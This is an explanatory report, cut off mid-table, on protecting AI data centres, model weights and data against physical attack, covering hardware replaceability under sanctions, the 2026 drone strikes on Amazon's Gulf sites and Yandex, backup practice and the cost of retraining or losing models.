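# Protecting AI data centres, models and data against physical attack

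## What an AI data centre holds and what an attacker may want from it

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. During training, the computers process a large body of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers inside a model, often billions or trillions of them, until its output is good enough. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference, and it uses similar machines. The research institute Epoch AI tracks 99 of these sites. Their computers can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts, and cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City.

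Until recently, data centre security mostly meant keeping out hackers and intruders. It became a military matter too in 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March and Ukrainian drones hit three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in October. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes data centres as hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and labour-intensive to build. This is true of the buildings and machines, but much of the value inside consists of files, which can have copies elsewhere.

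### The machines

The most important machines are the accelerators, chips that do many AI calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google and Amazon design their own. Operators pack the chips close together so that they can exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

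*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the rest of the computing equipment. Each accelerator has stacks of very fast memory in the same package, so it can read the model's numbers quickly. Fast links connect the accelerators inside a rack, and a second network connects the racks, so that tens of thousands of chips can constantly share intermediate results during training and work as one machine. Hardware in a cluster of this size fails daily, sometimes hourly, and a single failed computer can halt a training run of several weeks.

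Drives inside the servers and fast shared file systems hold the data the chips need now. A cheaper layer, object storage, keeps enormous numbers of files as separate labelled units and can grow to millions of terabytes.

Electricity comes from the public grid, from a power plant on the site (often gas turbines), or from both, with diesel generators in reserve. Nearly all of it turns into heat. Fans cannot remove the heat of a 100-kilowatt rack, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. Without power or cooling, the chips have to stop, even if they are undamaged.

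A data centre also holds people: electricians, network engineers, guards, and the administrators who know how all its parts work together. When a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost in September 2026, the staff were in a shelter elsewhere. They survived and moved the work to other sites.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion for construction and computing equipment and takes around two years to build. Official advice on protecting such a site as a whole is still incomplete. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment, and NIST has left the perimeter, building, power, cooling, supply chain and personnel to a separate project.

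### The information

The central file contains the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The file's size depends on how many parameters there are and how precisely the computer stores each one. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, a common precision in training, or 1 terabyte at one byte each, a coarser format that makes the model cheaper to run.

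A checkpoint is larger. It is a saved state of a training run from which the run can continue, and the weights alone are not enough for that. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, give the usual breakdown. For every parameter, the training program keeps:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the weight,
- 12 bytes for the optimizer, the part of the program that decides how to change each weight. These consist of a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages, one of recent corrections and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each.

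A full checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, or about 14 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model. *FastPersist* (2024) gives the same total, plus some small items such as the run's position in the training data. The figure also agrees with *LLMTailor* (2026), where a checkpoint takes up at least seven times as much space as the 16-bit model. The weights alone are enough to run the model, but a training run that resumes without the optimizer's averages can show large spikes and noisy updates. The 14-byte figure assumes the most common optimizer, Adam, and the most common mix of precisions, so a laboratory's own figure may differ.

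Operators save checkpoints because of ordinary breakdowns, and did so long before anyone attacked data centres with drones. Han and colleagues note that during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model, the job stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, or nearly eight a day. Without checkpoints, each would have sent the run back to its start.

Training data can take up far more storage than the model, especially when they include video and audio. They are also costly to collect, clean and document, and Guo and Tomlinson count their long-term preservation among the major investments of AI development. User data include prompts, the model's answers, the logs that operators keep for security and audits, and the company documents that some systems look up when they reply. The data centre also holds the programs that prepare the data, control the training and serve the model to users.

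### What can be copied

Every item in the second group can be copied exactly. Copying the 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed takes about 27 minutes, and the 14-terabyte checkpoint takes a little over three hours. Chips, transformers, chillers and experienced engineers cannot be copied this way, so an owner who loses them must buy, build, hire or train replacements, and may have to wait in a queue or ask a government's permission.

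Model weights are far more expensive to make than to copy. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the weights of leading models as the product of investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and says a thief can easily use them. It adds that the size of the files helps the defender. A person can't memorise a terabyte of weights as they could an idea or an algorithm, and moving that much data out unnoticed is harder than moving a document.

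Although files can be copied, the last hour of a training run, or a document that a user uploaded a minute ago, may exist in only one place until the next backup. A copy is also of little use without machines to run it on. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian translation of a Scientific American article by Stokel-Walker, reports that only about one in 20 MiroHost customers suffered from the loss of the Kyiv building, because the company had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. A web host can do this with ordinary servers, but an AI company would need to reserve accelerators, perhaps many thousands of them, and keeping them idle is very expensive.

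### Losing access and losing data

Engineers distinguish between the availability and the durability of data. Availability is the share of time in which a service or its data can be used. Durability is the probability that stored data still exist after a given time, whether or not anyone can reach them immediately. People often say that a system "lost" data when the data were only temporarily unavailable.

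*Data centre security* (2023), guidance for owners from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and National Cyber Security Centre, describes two accidents in 2021 that show the difference. In October, a misconfigured piece of network equipment cut the connections between Meta's data centres. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for more than six hours, or about 0.07 per cent of a year, partly because engineers had to travel to the sites to repair it. The outage affected billions of people but not durability, because the fault was in the connections rather than the stored data. In March, a fire had destroyed one of four data centres on the Strasbourg campus of the French company OVHcloud and damaged another. Clients with a second copy elsewhere faced an interruption, while those whose only copy was in the burnt building lost their data permanently.

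Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, arrange their sites with such accidents in mind. An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network, and the provider intends it to fail separately from nearby zones. A region is a group of zones in one geographic area, close enough together that a provider can keep the same data up to date in several of them. Other regions may be in another country or on another continent. Keeping copies in several zones therefore protects against a fire or a power fault in one of them, but a flood or a war may require a copy in another region. After the strikes in the Gulf, Amazon said that most of its customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

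For inference, a distant region is a good substitute if it has free accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes roughly 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, whereas a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Training is harder to move because a large run needs a great many chips that constantly exchange results, and a second cluster of that size may not exist or may be busy. Some companies link several distant sites by dedicated fibre for a single run, which gives them more room and some tolerance of faults, but also more connections to defend.

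### The four aims of an attack

Security engineers usually describe what they protect in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means that people can use it when they need it. An attacker on a data centre can have four aims, which correspond to these properties as follows.

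| Aim | What the attacker does | Property at stake | Does a spare copy of the data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Wrecks machines or erases data for good | Availability, and durability if no other copy exists | Yes for the data, no for the machines |
| Interrupt | Stops the service for a time and leaves the assets intact | Availability | Only with other machines to run it on |
| Steal | Copies data out without permission (exfiltration) | Confidentiality | No |
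| Tamper | Alters data, weights or code so that they fail or mislead | Integrity | Yes, if the copy is older than the change and the owner notices |

Destruction and interruption both take equipment out of use, but a burnt chip will not work again when the power returns. A thief who copies a model or data leaves the original in place, so the owner may not know that anything happened. Tampering can also go unnoticed. An attacker who "poisons" training data, by adding false or altered examples, can make a model unreliable without touching the model itself, and the next backup will preserve the damage. Tampering can also look like an accident. Guo and Tomlinson describe chips that pass the manufacturer's tests but later return wrong results without any error message, because of a fault rather than an attack.

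NPSA's *Data Centre Security*, the short version of the British guidance, rated physical attacks and destructive cyber attacks that aim to disrupt service as less likely than attacks that aim to acquire or degrade data. That rating dates from 2022 and applied to a country at peace. It is probably still right for most owners in most places, but it would be a poor guide for an operator in Kyiv, Dubai or Moscow today.

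### The attackers

States at war seek to deprive the enemy of services, military computing or future technology. In December 2026 Russia's defence ministry justified a drone strike on a data centre in Dnipro, Ukraine, by claiming that Ukraine's forces relied on it to process intelligence and satellite images, according to the Russian technology site CNews (*Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ*, 2026). The strikes on Yandex appeared to target Russia's plans to develop AI, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.

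Intelligence agencies and the hacking groups that work for them seek secrets they can use, or hidden access that would let them sabotage a system later. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, who drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, give China and Russia as examples of such adversaries. They judge that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand the most advanced state attackers.

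Criminals want money, which they can get by selling stolen data or demanding a ransom for its return. Saboteurs want to damage the data centre or stop it from operating. They may act for a political cause, out of a grudge, or on behalf of a state that wants to hide its involvement.

Insiders may share any of these motives, but they already have access. NPSA defines an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, and counts contractors, suppliers and customers as well as employees. Guo and Tomlinson would add AI agents, which are programs that act on their own with the access rights an operator has given them.

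No owner can afford the best defence against all of these attackers at once. Concrete and air defence do not stop a bribed administrator, and encryption does not stop a drone. An owner therefore has to decide what to protect first, considering that machines can be replaced and information can be copied.

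## When AI hardware can be replaced, and when it cannot

How much an owner should spend on guarding a machine depends partly on its replaceability, meaning how much a replacement would cost, how long it would take and whose permission the owner would need. The replacement must be able to do the same work, but it doesn't have to be the same model. An owner who loses a thousand old chips can replace them with a hundred new ones that do the same work, even if nobody sells the old chip any more.

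### Price, time and permission

One of the definition's three tests is price, which means the full cost of getting back to work, including the building, the power and cooling equipment and the installation. Roman Chustuzian of the investment company Kama Flow says in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant (*Цели обработки данных*, 2026) that, by his company's estimate, a modern Russian data centre with 2,000 racks and about 20 megawatts costs around 12 billion roubles without servers, and the servers cost more than the building and its engineering. What the owner originally paid may be a poor guide to the replacement cost, because the average price of a server in Russia rose four- to fivefold between 2022 and 2026, according to the same article.

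Replacement time runs from the loss of a machine until a new one is doing the same work. It includes the wait in the manufacturer's queue, transport, assembly and testing. Paying more can shorten some of these stages, but it helps much less if the factory has already sold next year's output.

Replacing AI hardware requires permission from those who can block it. A government may forbid the export of a chip, a manufacturer may refuse to sell to a country, and a grid company may decline to connect a site. A buyer who is refused may find no lawful seller, even with plenty of money.

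### The case for protecting data first

One reason to protect data before machines is that owners can buy machines again. This reasoning holds only if equivalent machines are for sale, they arrive soon enough, and the data survive elsewhere in the meantime. If all of this is true, an owner hit by a drone strike loses money and some months of work. If the data do not survive, the owner may have nothing to run on the new machines.

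Amazon committed to replacing the equipment damaged in the strikes on its Gulf sites, according to Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. But in September 2026, six months after the strikes, it concluded that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites.

However, Amazon is unusually well placed to buy replacements. It designs some of its own accelerators, and no sanctions cut it off from Nvidia. Yandex's three supercomputers, by contrast, run on Nvidia's A100 chips. American export restrictions on Russia cover the A100, the newer H100 and any system that contains either, according to *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin* on the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz. Yandex therefore could not buy an identical cluster both legally and quickly, whatever its budget.

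Nvidia stopped deliveries to Russia in 2022, and Russian buyers partly filled the gap with "parallel imports", which bring goods in without the manufacturer's consent. Alexey Boyko of MForum Analytics warned in Prime's *Эксперты рассказали, чем "Яндекс" может заменить процессоры Nvidia* (2023) that this channel could not supply enough chips. He added that buyers would have no technical support, updates or warranty, and that someone might disable the devices remotely. Still, the channel can supply a whole supercomputer. According to The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer, controlled by Putin’s daughter*, the independent outlet T-invariant found that the university bought the machine's Nvidia equipment through a Chinese intermediary, and that the machine is worth at least 37.4 million dollars.

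Russian companies can also buy Chinese accelerators. The Russian technology group T1 says it ran more than 1,000 tests of over 20 AI models on alternatives to Nvidia. According to CNews' *ИТ-холдинг «Т1» проверил более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативах Nvidia* (2026), Chinese chips cut the cost of inference by a factor of 2 to 2.5 for document assistants and company knowledge searches, with answers of comparable quality. But T1 still recommends Nvidia for training, fine-tuning and running the largest language models. These are the company's own claims, and it did not test a replacement for a whole training cluster. If they are right, a sanctioned owner can replace its inference capacity more easily than its training capacity.

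So Amazon can buy equivalent machines, but Yandex cannot do so lawfully, although it can get some at a higher price and with less certainty.

### How long the wait is

Many of the lead times that journalists published in autumn 2026 come from Russia, where the strikes on Yandex led several companies to seek equipment at once. These lead times reflect sanctions as well as the worldwide shortage, so they may not apply to American or European buyers.

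Chustuzian told Kommersant that replacing a data centre's engineering equipment takes two to six months, constructing a new building takes about a year and a half, and replacing a lost supercomputer under sanctions could take up to two years. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* cites an industry source who expected replacement equipment to take up to six months to arrive. Other market participants thought it nearly impossible to get a significant volume of servers before the end of 2026. Jauns.lv's *Ukrainas dronu triecienos cietušo "Yandex" superdatoru atjaunošana varētu prasīt vairākus gadus* reports that specialists consulted by the Russian television channel TV Rain estimated it would take one to three years to restore a supercomputer damaged by explosion or fire.

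Getting a power connection can take as long as getting the machines. In Vedomosti's *Российским дата-центрам не хватает электричества на обучение новых ИИ-моделей* (2025), Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI technology development, complained that connecting a large new data centre takes a year and that owners cannot get as much power from the grid as they need. After the strikes, a manager at RTK-DC, a large Russian operator, still said that the main limit on new sites was getting power in the right place.

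| What the owner must restore | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering equipment such as power and cooling | 2 to 6 months | Kommersant |
| Replacement equipment for Yandex's damaged sites | Up to 6 months | The Insider |
| Grid connection for a large new site | About a year, if there is power to allot | Vedomosti |
| A new building | About 1.5 years | Kommersant |
| A supercomputer under sanctions | Up to 2 years, or 1 to 3 years | Kommersant, Jauns.lv |

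Manufacturers usually build large transformers and gas turbines to order, so an owner who loses one may wait more than six months for a replacement.

Memory supply may delay accelerators everywhere, because the fast memory packaged with each chip, known as high-bandwidth memory, comes from only a few makers. *«Яндекс» может остаться без дата-центров на годы* (2026), from the Belarusian news site Charter97, reports that Micron, one of the world's largest memory makers, has already sold nearly all its output for 2027 and is now negotiating deliveries for 2028. This is weak evidence, because Charter97 took it from a Ukrainian site, which took it from a Russian channel about public procurement, and it concerns memory in general rather than high-bandwidth memory. However, a supercomputer specialist quoted in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* similarly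 said that chips and other components are backlogged worldwide and that money alone would not solve the problem.

### Which part sets the rebuilding time

An owner can order chips while builders pour concrete, so the total wait is the time taken by the slowest of the parallel jobs, plus any work that has to follow them. Before the present shortage, Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, built a supercomputer in three to four months, and Nebius, a Dutch cloud company founded by former Yandex employees, took about six, CNews reported in 2023.

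If a fire destroys the servers and cooling in one hall but leaves the building standing, new equipment arrives within six months. Assembly takes another three to six, so the hall works again after nine to twelve months. If the building is also destroyed, construction takes 18 months and assembly brings the total to 21 to 24, unless the owner can start assembly in finished halls while others are still being built. In both cases, an owner under sanctions may still be waiting for accelerators when everything else is ready.

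An owner who is free to buy chips and already has a place in the queue will probably wait longest for the building and its power, whereas Yandex would wait longest for the chips. The wait for a building and power gives an owner a reason to rebuild on the old site, where the grid connection may survive, although the attacker already knows the address.

Prefabricated data centres in containers are a quicker way to house a small supercomputer. Kommersant reports that container units for AI can each support up to 300 kilowatts and that one Russian maker, Datark, now produces 50 modules a year. Two of the largest units would have enough capacity for Yandex's best supercomputer, which draws 583 kilowatts, but a one-gigawatt site would need more than 3,000.

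### What a lost site costs

A simple formula combines the price and the time:

L = R + v × T × (1 − s)

L is the loss, R is the cost of rebuilding, v is the value of the site's output per day, T is the number of days until the site works again, and s is the share of its work that other sites take over in the meantime. The owner pays only for the rebuilding if s is 1, but also loses the full value of each day's output during the outage if s is 0.

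Take a site with a capacity of one gigawatt that cost 30 billion dollars, close to the 32 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene. The owner writes it off over five years, or 1,825 days, which comes to about 16 million dollars a day. If the site is out of use for 18 months and nothing takes over its work, the interruption costs about 9 billion dollars. This result depends on several assumptions:

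- The daily output is worth exactly the daily write-off. The owner presumably expected more than that, or the site would not have been a good investment.
- The whole site loses value evenly over five years. Chips may lose it faster, and buildings last much longer.
- The rebuilding takes 18 months, the Russian estimate for a building. Abilene takes around two years.
- No other site helps, so s is 0.

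The next table varies the case. The 1 billion dollars for a repair is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Case | R | T | s | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site destroyed, no substitute | $30 billion | 18 months | 0 | $39 billion |
| Site destroyed, half the work moved | $30 billion | 18 months | 0.5 | $34.5 billion |
| Power and cooling destroyed, no substitute | $1 billion | 6 months | 0 | $4 billion |
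| Power and cooling destroyed, half the work moved | $1 billion | 6 months | 0.5 | $2.5 billion |

In the repair cases, the interruption costs more than the repair. If no other site could help, spare parts that brought the site back one month earlier would save about half a billion dollars, so they can be worth buying even if they sit in a warehouse for years.

The owner's net loss is smaller than the 39 billion dollar bill, because the replacement site is newer. Suppose the old site was two years old at the time of the attack, with three years left on the books. After the 18-month outage it would have had a year and a half left, while the new one has five years. At 6 billion dollars a year, the extra three and a half years are worth 21 billion, which reduces the net loss to 18 billion, the old site's book value when it was attacked. If the output was worth more than the write-off, as it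 probably was, the net loss is higher.

The share s depends on whether the other site has free accelerators and a usable copy of the model, the software and the users' data. An owner may also have to choose which work to give up. Before the strikes, Yandex's servers answered requests by day, and an automatic system switched some of the servers to training in the evening, a Yandex executive said in an interview cited by CNews. A company that loses many servers will probably keep its search engine running and postpone training.

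The formula leaves out the value of permanently lost data, harm to people, and how far a laboratory falls behind its rivals during a long setback.

### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones attacked three of Yandex's five Russian data centres within four nights. Kyiv called the attacks retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*).

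| Night | Site | Capacity | What Yandex reported | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | About 12 MW | Completely halted | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| 8–9 October | Kaluga | 63 MW | Partly disabled | None |
| 10–11 October | Vladimir region | About 40 MW | Completely halted | Galushkin |

Kommersant adds these up to about 115 megawatts of lost capacity. That is probably too high, since part of the Kaluga site kept working. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that the company had lost at least half its computing power, but he no longer works for Yandex. According to volny.centrum.cz, the broadcaster's satellite images of Vladimir show damaged roofs, traces of fire, and hits on five of the nine buildings.

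The outages affected taxis, food delivery, e-mail and payments, and The Insider found disruptions in at least six countries. Two Russian government systems, one for veterinary oversight and one for tracing pesticides, went into emergency mode. Yandex Cloud, which rents out computing, had about 64,000 customers by the middle of the year. It advised them to use other sites and arranged for three competitors, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, to take in customers' services more quickly. Yandex restored its key services by the end of the month.

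Other operators had little spare capacity to offer. Even before the attacks, Russia's unmet demand for data centre capacity was 150 to 200 megawatts, according to Kommersant. An industry source in Kommersant's *Удары по ЦОДам «Яндекса» могут привести к подорожанию «железа» и облачных услуг* (2026) said that Yandex had stopped reserving capacity for other companies to keep it for itself.

ComNews, a Russian trade publication, calculated that a full day's outage would cost Yandex about 4 billion roubles. That is close to the daily revenue of the whole group, including taxis and online shopping. CNews puts the group's third-quarter revenue at 410.6 billion roubles, or about 4.5 billion a day, while operating profit was only about 0.7 billion a day. Most services came back at least partly within days, so the real daily loss was probably well below the ComNews figure. Yandex withdrew its financial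 forecasts for 2026. But it did not plan to raise capital spending, because it had already invested in reserve capacity and equipment.

### Whether the supercomputers survived

For more than two weeks Yandex said nothing about the condition of its supercomputers. T-invariant asked four computing specialists, and all were convinced that the company's computing capacity had suffered serious damage (republished in English by Meduza, 2026).

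Their explanation was soot. Yandex's data centres use free cooling, in which fans draw in outside air and push it through filters and past the servers. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* confirms that outdoor air cools the racks in both winter and summer. The specialists argued that if a building burns, the fans can carry smoke to servers the flames never reach. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so its particles can bridge the closely spaced metal lines on a circuit board and cause short circuits. Combustion products can also corrode the contacts. Liquid-cooled parts would be better protected, but Yandex had only begun to introduce liquid cooling that summer. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, according to the summary in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, and replacing ruined A100s could take years.

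On 26 October Yandex gave a different account, saying in a statement that all three machines were unharmed and had been moved to more secure locations (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). The company said they would train language models again once back online, but did not say when that would be.

Neither account has independent confirmation. The specialists described a real mechanism and cooling system, but they could not inspect the servers, and the damage would depend on the filters and on how far the fire was from the racks. Anton Dautov, commercial director of the company Relevant, warned in Nakanune's *"Яндекс" после атак* (2026) that photographs and video cannot show the real damage, since a fire in one zone need not destroy the whole data centre. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it had investors and customers to reassure.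 If it really was setting up all three at new sites less than three weeks after the first strike, a half-year cleaning of every server cannot have been necessary. The company may still have cleaned or replaced some servers and then described the machines as unharmed. On balance, its statement is better evidence than the specialists' inference from smoke, but only a return to service or a fresh test run would settle the question.

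Even by Yandex's account, the strikes interrupted the work. The machines were still offline on 26 October, 18 days after the strike on Sasovo and 15 days after the one on Vladimir. In the formula, R may have been small for these machines while T kept growing.

### Why old chips may not be worth replacing like for like

Yandex's supercomputers were impressive when they appeared in 2021, but other owners have since installed faster ones. The largest, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 A100 chips in 199 servers, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. It entered the Top500, a world ranking based on a standard calculation test called Linpack, in 19th place and had fallen to 101st by June 2026. Over the same period, Galushkin fell from 36th to 134th and Lyapunov from 40th to 161st.

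In the Linpack test, the three Yandex machines together reach 50.4 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), while Nebius's first supercomputer reached 46.5 on its own in 2023. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that Nebius's second has a theoretical peak of 338 petaflops, against 29 for Chervonenkis. An owner who lost Chervonenkis and could buy freely would therefore choose fewer, newer chips, which take up less room and usually do more work for the same electricity. R should be today's price for hardware that does the same work, which may be well below the price of the original machine.

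This makes it hard to believe the estimate a source gave Kommersant, that restoring the three supercomputers would cost several hundred billion roubles. Sberbank's entire 82-megawatt data centre at Balakovo has a budget of 122 billion roubles, and Yandex's total capital spending was 115 billion in the first nine months of the year. The source may have included much more than the three machines.

Newer chips can require changes to halls and software. An air-cooled hall cannot take the densest racks without alterations. In June 2026, CNews reported that Yandex's engineers were adding racks with heat exchangers to existing halls to avoid a complete rebuild. Programs written for Nvidia chips may need changes before they run well on a Chinese accelerator.

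Sanctions matter most here because they cover the A100's successors as well as the A100 itself, so Yandex cannot order a better chip as an American owner would. A five-year-old chip that a company in Texas might be about to retire can therefore be worth guarding closely in Russia. This is an exception to the data-first argument, and it comes from the permission test rather than the chip's original price.

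### The data that Yandex lost

On 23 October Yandex said that it had recovered about 90 per cent of its cloud customers' data, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *«Яндекс» признал потерю 2,8% данных Yandex Cloud после атак на дата-центры*. By 10 November it had recovered 97.16 per cent and declared the rest lost. For the roughly 7 per cent of data recovered between those dates, the strikes had affected availability but not durability.

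News reports disagree about what the 2.84 per cent is a share of. Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА*, which relays the company's statement, describes it as a share of the customer data stored on the Yandex Cloud platform, and Inc. Russia (2026) also calls it a share of the stored volume. Udinmwen (2026), in *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*, describes it as a share of the data that the strikes affected. Ekonomichna Pravda's headline, *Російський "Яндекс" безповоротно втратив дані 3% клієнтів після атак дронів*, gives it as a share of customers, although the article itself refers to data.

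The accounts closest to the company's words support the first reading. If it is right, the total includes data that were never in the damaged buildings, and the share lost inside those buildings was higher than 2.84 per cent. Yandex has not disclosed how many customers lost data. The figure covers only customers' data, not Yandex's own models.

Yandex blamed the data loss on critical damage to equipment and the absence of customers' backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools "did not lose any data", according to the translation in Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Until the loss, customers had to switch on backups themselves. Backups are now on by default for every new virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents), though customers can opt out.

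Carnegie Endowment's *Data Retrievability and Back-Up Arrangements* notes that businesses share responsibility for configuring backups with the cloud provider, but may not know about the tools or may be unable to set them up. Customers are therefore not solely to blame when they have no backup. Automatic backups by default help these customers because they get a copy without having to know that they need one. Whether that copy survives the next attack depends on where the provider keeps it.

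In both the Gulf and Russia, some data had no surviving copy elsewhere, although keeping a second copy is an old and well-known precaution. Putting data first is a mostly sound rule, but Yandex shows that the ability to buy new machines is a poor reason for it. Yandex's chips are hard to replace, so it cannot neglect them. Backups should still come early in its plans because they are easy to make. Copying even a 14-terabyte checkpoint takes a few hours, while protecting a large data centre against drones costs at least hundreds of millions of roubles, according to Kommersant's sources.

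## What stored models and data are worth to their owner and to a thief

A backup that takes a few hours to copy can save an owner from retraining a lost model, but it does not stop a thief, who needs only one copy. How much to spend on preventing loss and theft depends on two values that people often confuse, what the model is worth to its owner and what it is worth to a thief.

### The owner's value and the thief's value

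A file's value to its owner is what the owner would lose if an attacker destroyed the last copy, which is the cost of making the file again plus the income lost in the meantime. Its value to a thief is what the thief gains from one copy while the owner keeps the others. That can't be much more than the cost of getting something equally good another way, such as by training a model, paying for access to one or downloading a free one.

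If losing the last copy would cost the owner $1 billion, and each site has a 1 per cent chance per year of permanently losing its data, the owner's expected loss with a single copy is $10 million a year. With copies at two sites that fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss falls to $100,000 a year. Either copy is worth the same to a thief, so the backup doesn't reduce the value of a theft, and it gives the thief a second place to steal from.

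A theft also harms the owner, but the owner's loss does not necessarily equal the thief's gain. The owner still has the model, the customers and the staff, and mainly loses part of its lead over competitors. Other people may lose more, because someone who stole the weights could train away the model's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warns of a similar risk from distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. It says models made this way without permission will probably lack the original's safeguards.

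### What it costs to make a lost model again

The largest item that outsiders can estimate is computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the size of a training run into dollars with this formula:

cost = C ÷ (F × u × 3,600) × p

C is the number of calculations in the run, F is the most that one chip can do per second, and u is the share of F that the chip reaches in practice. The price of renting the chip for an hour, or 3,600 seconds, is p. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu set F at 989 trillion, u mostly between 0.15 and 0.35, and p mostly between $1.50 and $3. The table applies these values to three models, using estimates of C from Epoch AI.

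| Model | Who can download the weights | Calculations | Cost with middle values | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Anyone | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $15 million | $7–33 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nobody | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $170 million | $80–370 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Nobody | 5 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion | $0.6–2.8 billion |

These are rough figures. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and Denain and Wu chose their values for Chinese companies, whose chips have slower connections. Rental prices also overstate the cost for a company that owns its chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that estimates from rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as estimates from hardware wear and energy use. The formula can't be applied to most closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and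 Claude Opus 4.7, because Epoch AI gives no figure for their calculations.

The final training run is a small part of what a company spends to develop models. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6 per cent of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, training data generated by other models, and models that the companies never released. An owner who loses the weights but still has the code, the data and the records of the experiments has to repeat only the final run. If those are lost too, the owner must also repeat some of this other work, which could cost several times as much as the final run.

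Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale in November 2026 gives newer totals but no cost per model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If 10 to 23 per cent of that went to final runs, as at the other three companies, that half-year's final runs cost roughly $0.6 to $1.3 billion in total. Spending on final runs has probably risen since then, because Anthropic's total computing bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $8.95 billion in the first six months.

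Staff pay adds to the cost of hardware and energy. Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of a few models such as GPT-4. At that rate, the total is 1.4 to 2 times the cost of hardware and energy. These figures are old, and because they cover all development from the first experiments, repeating only the final run should take fewer people.

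The estimates above also leave out the price of reinforcement-learning environments and human feedback. An environment is a practice task, such as a faulty program to repair, together with a way to score the model's attempt. Human feedback is people's judgements about which of several answers is best. Developers use both after the main training to make a model more capable and useful. Both are stored as files, so an owner with a backup does not have to pay for them again.

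The revenue lost while retraining a model can exceed all of these costs. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months, because a developer who starts a shorter run later can use better chips and methods and overtake the longer one. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If the company lost every copy of every model and needed three months to train a replacement, it would lose about $11.6 billion in revenue, roughly ten times the high-end estimate for half a year's final runs. It would save little on computing in the meantime, since it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their machines.

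An attack is very unlikely to cause such a loss, because every site that runs a model in service has a copy of its weights. The files most at risk are those that nobody has copied yet, such as checkpoints from an unfinished training run, last week's experiment records or a new set of ratings.

### Which data an owner can make again

The data around a model differ widely in how easily an owner could get them back.

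| Kind of data | How the owner could get it again | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
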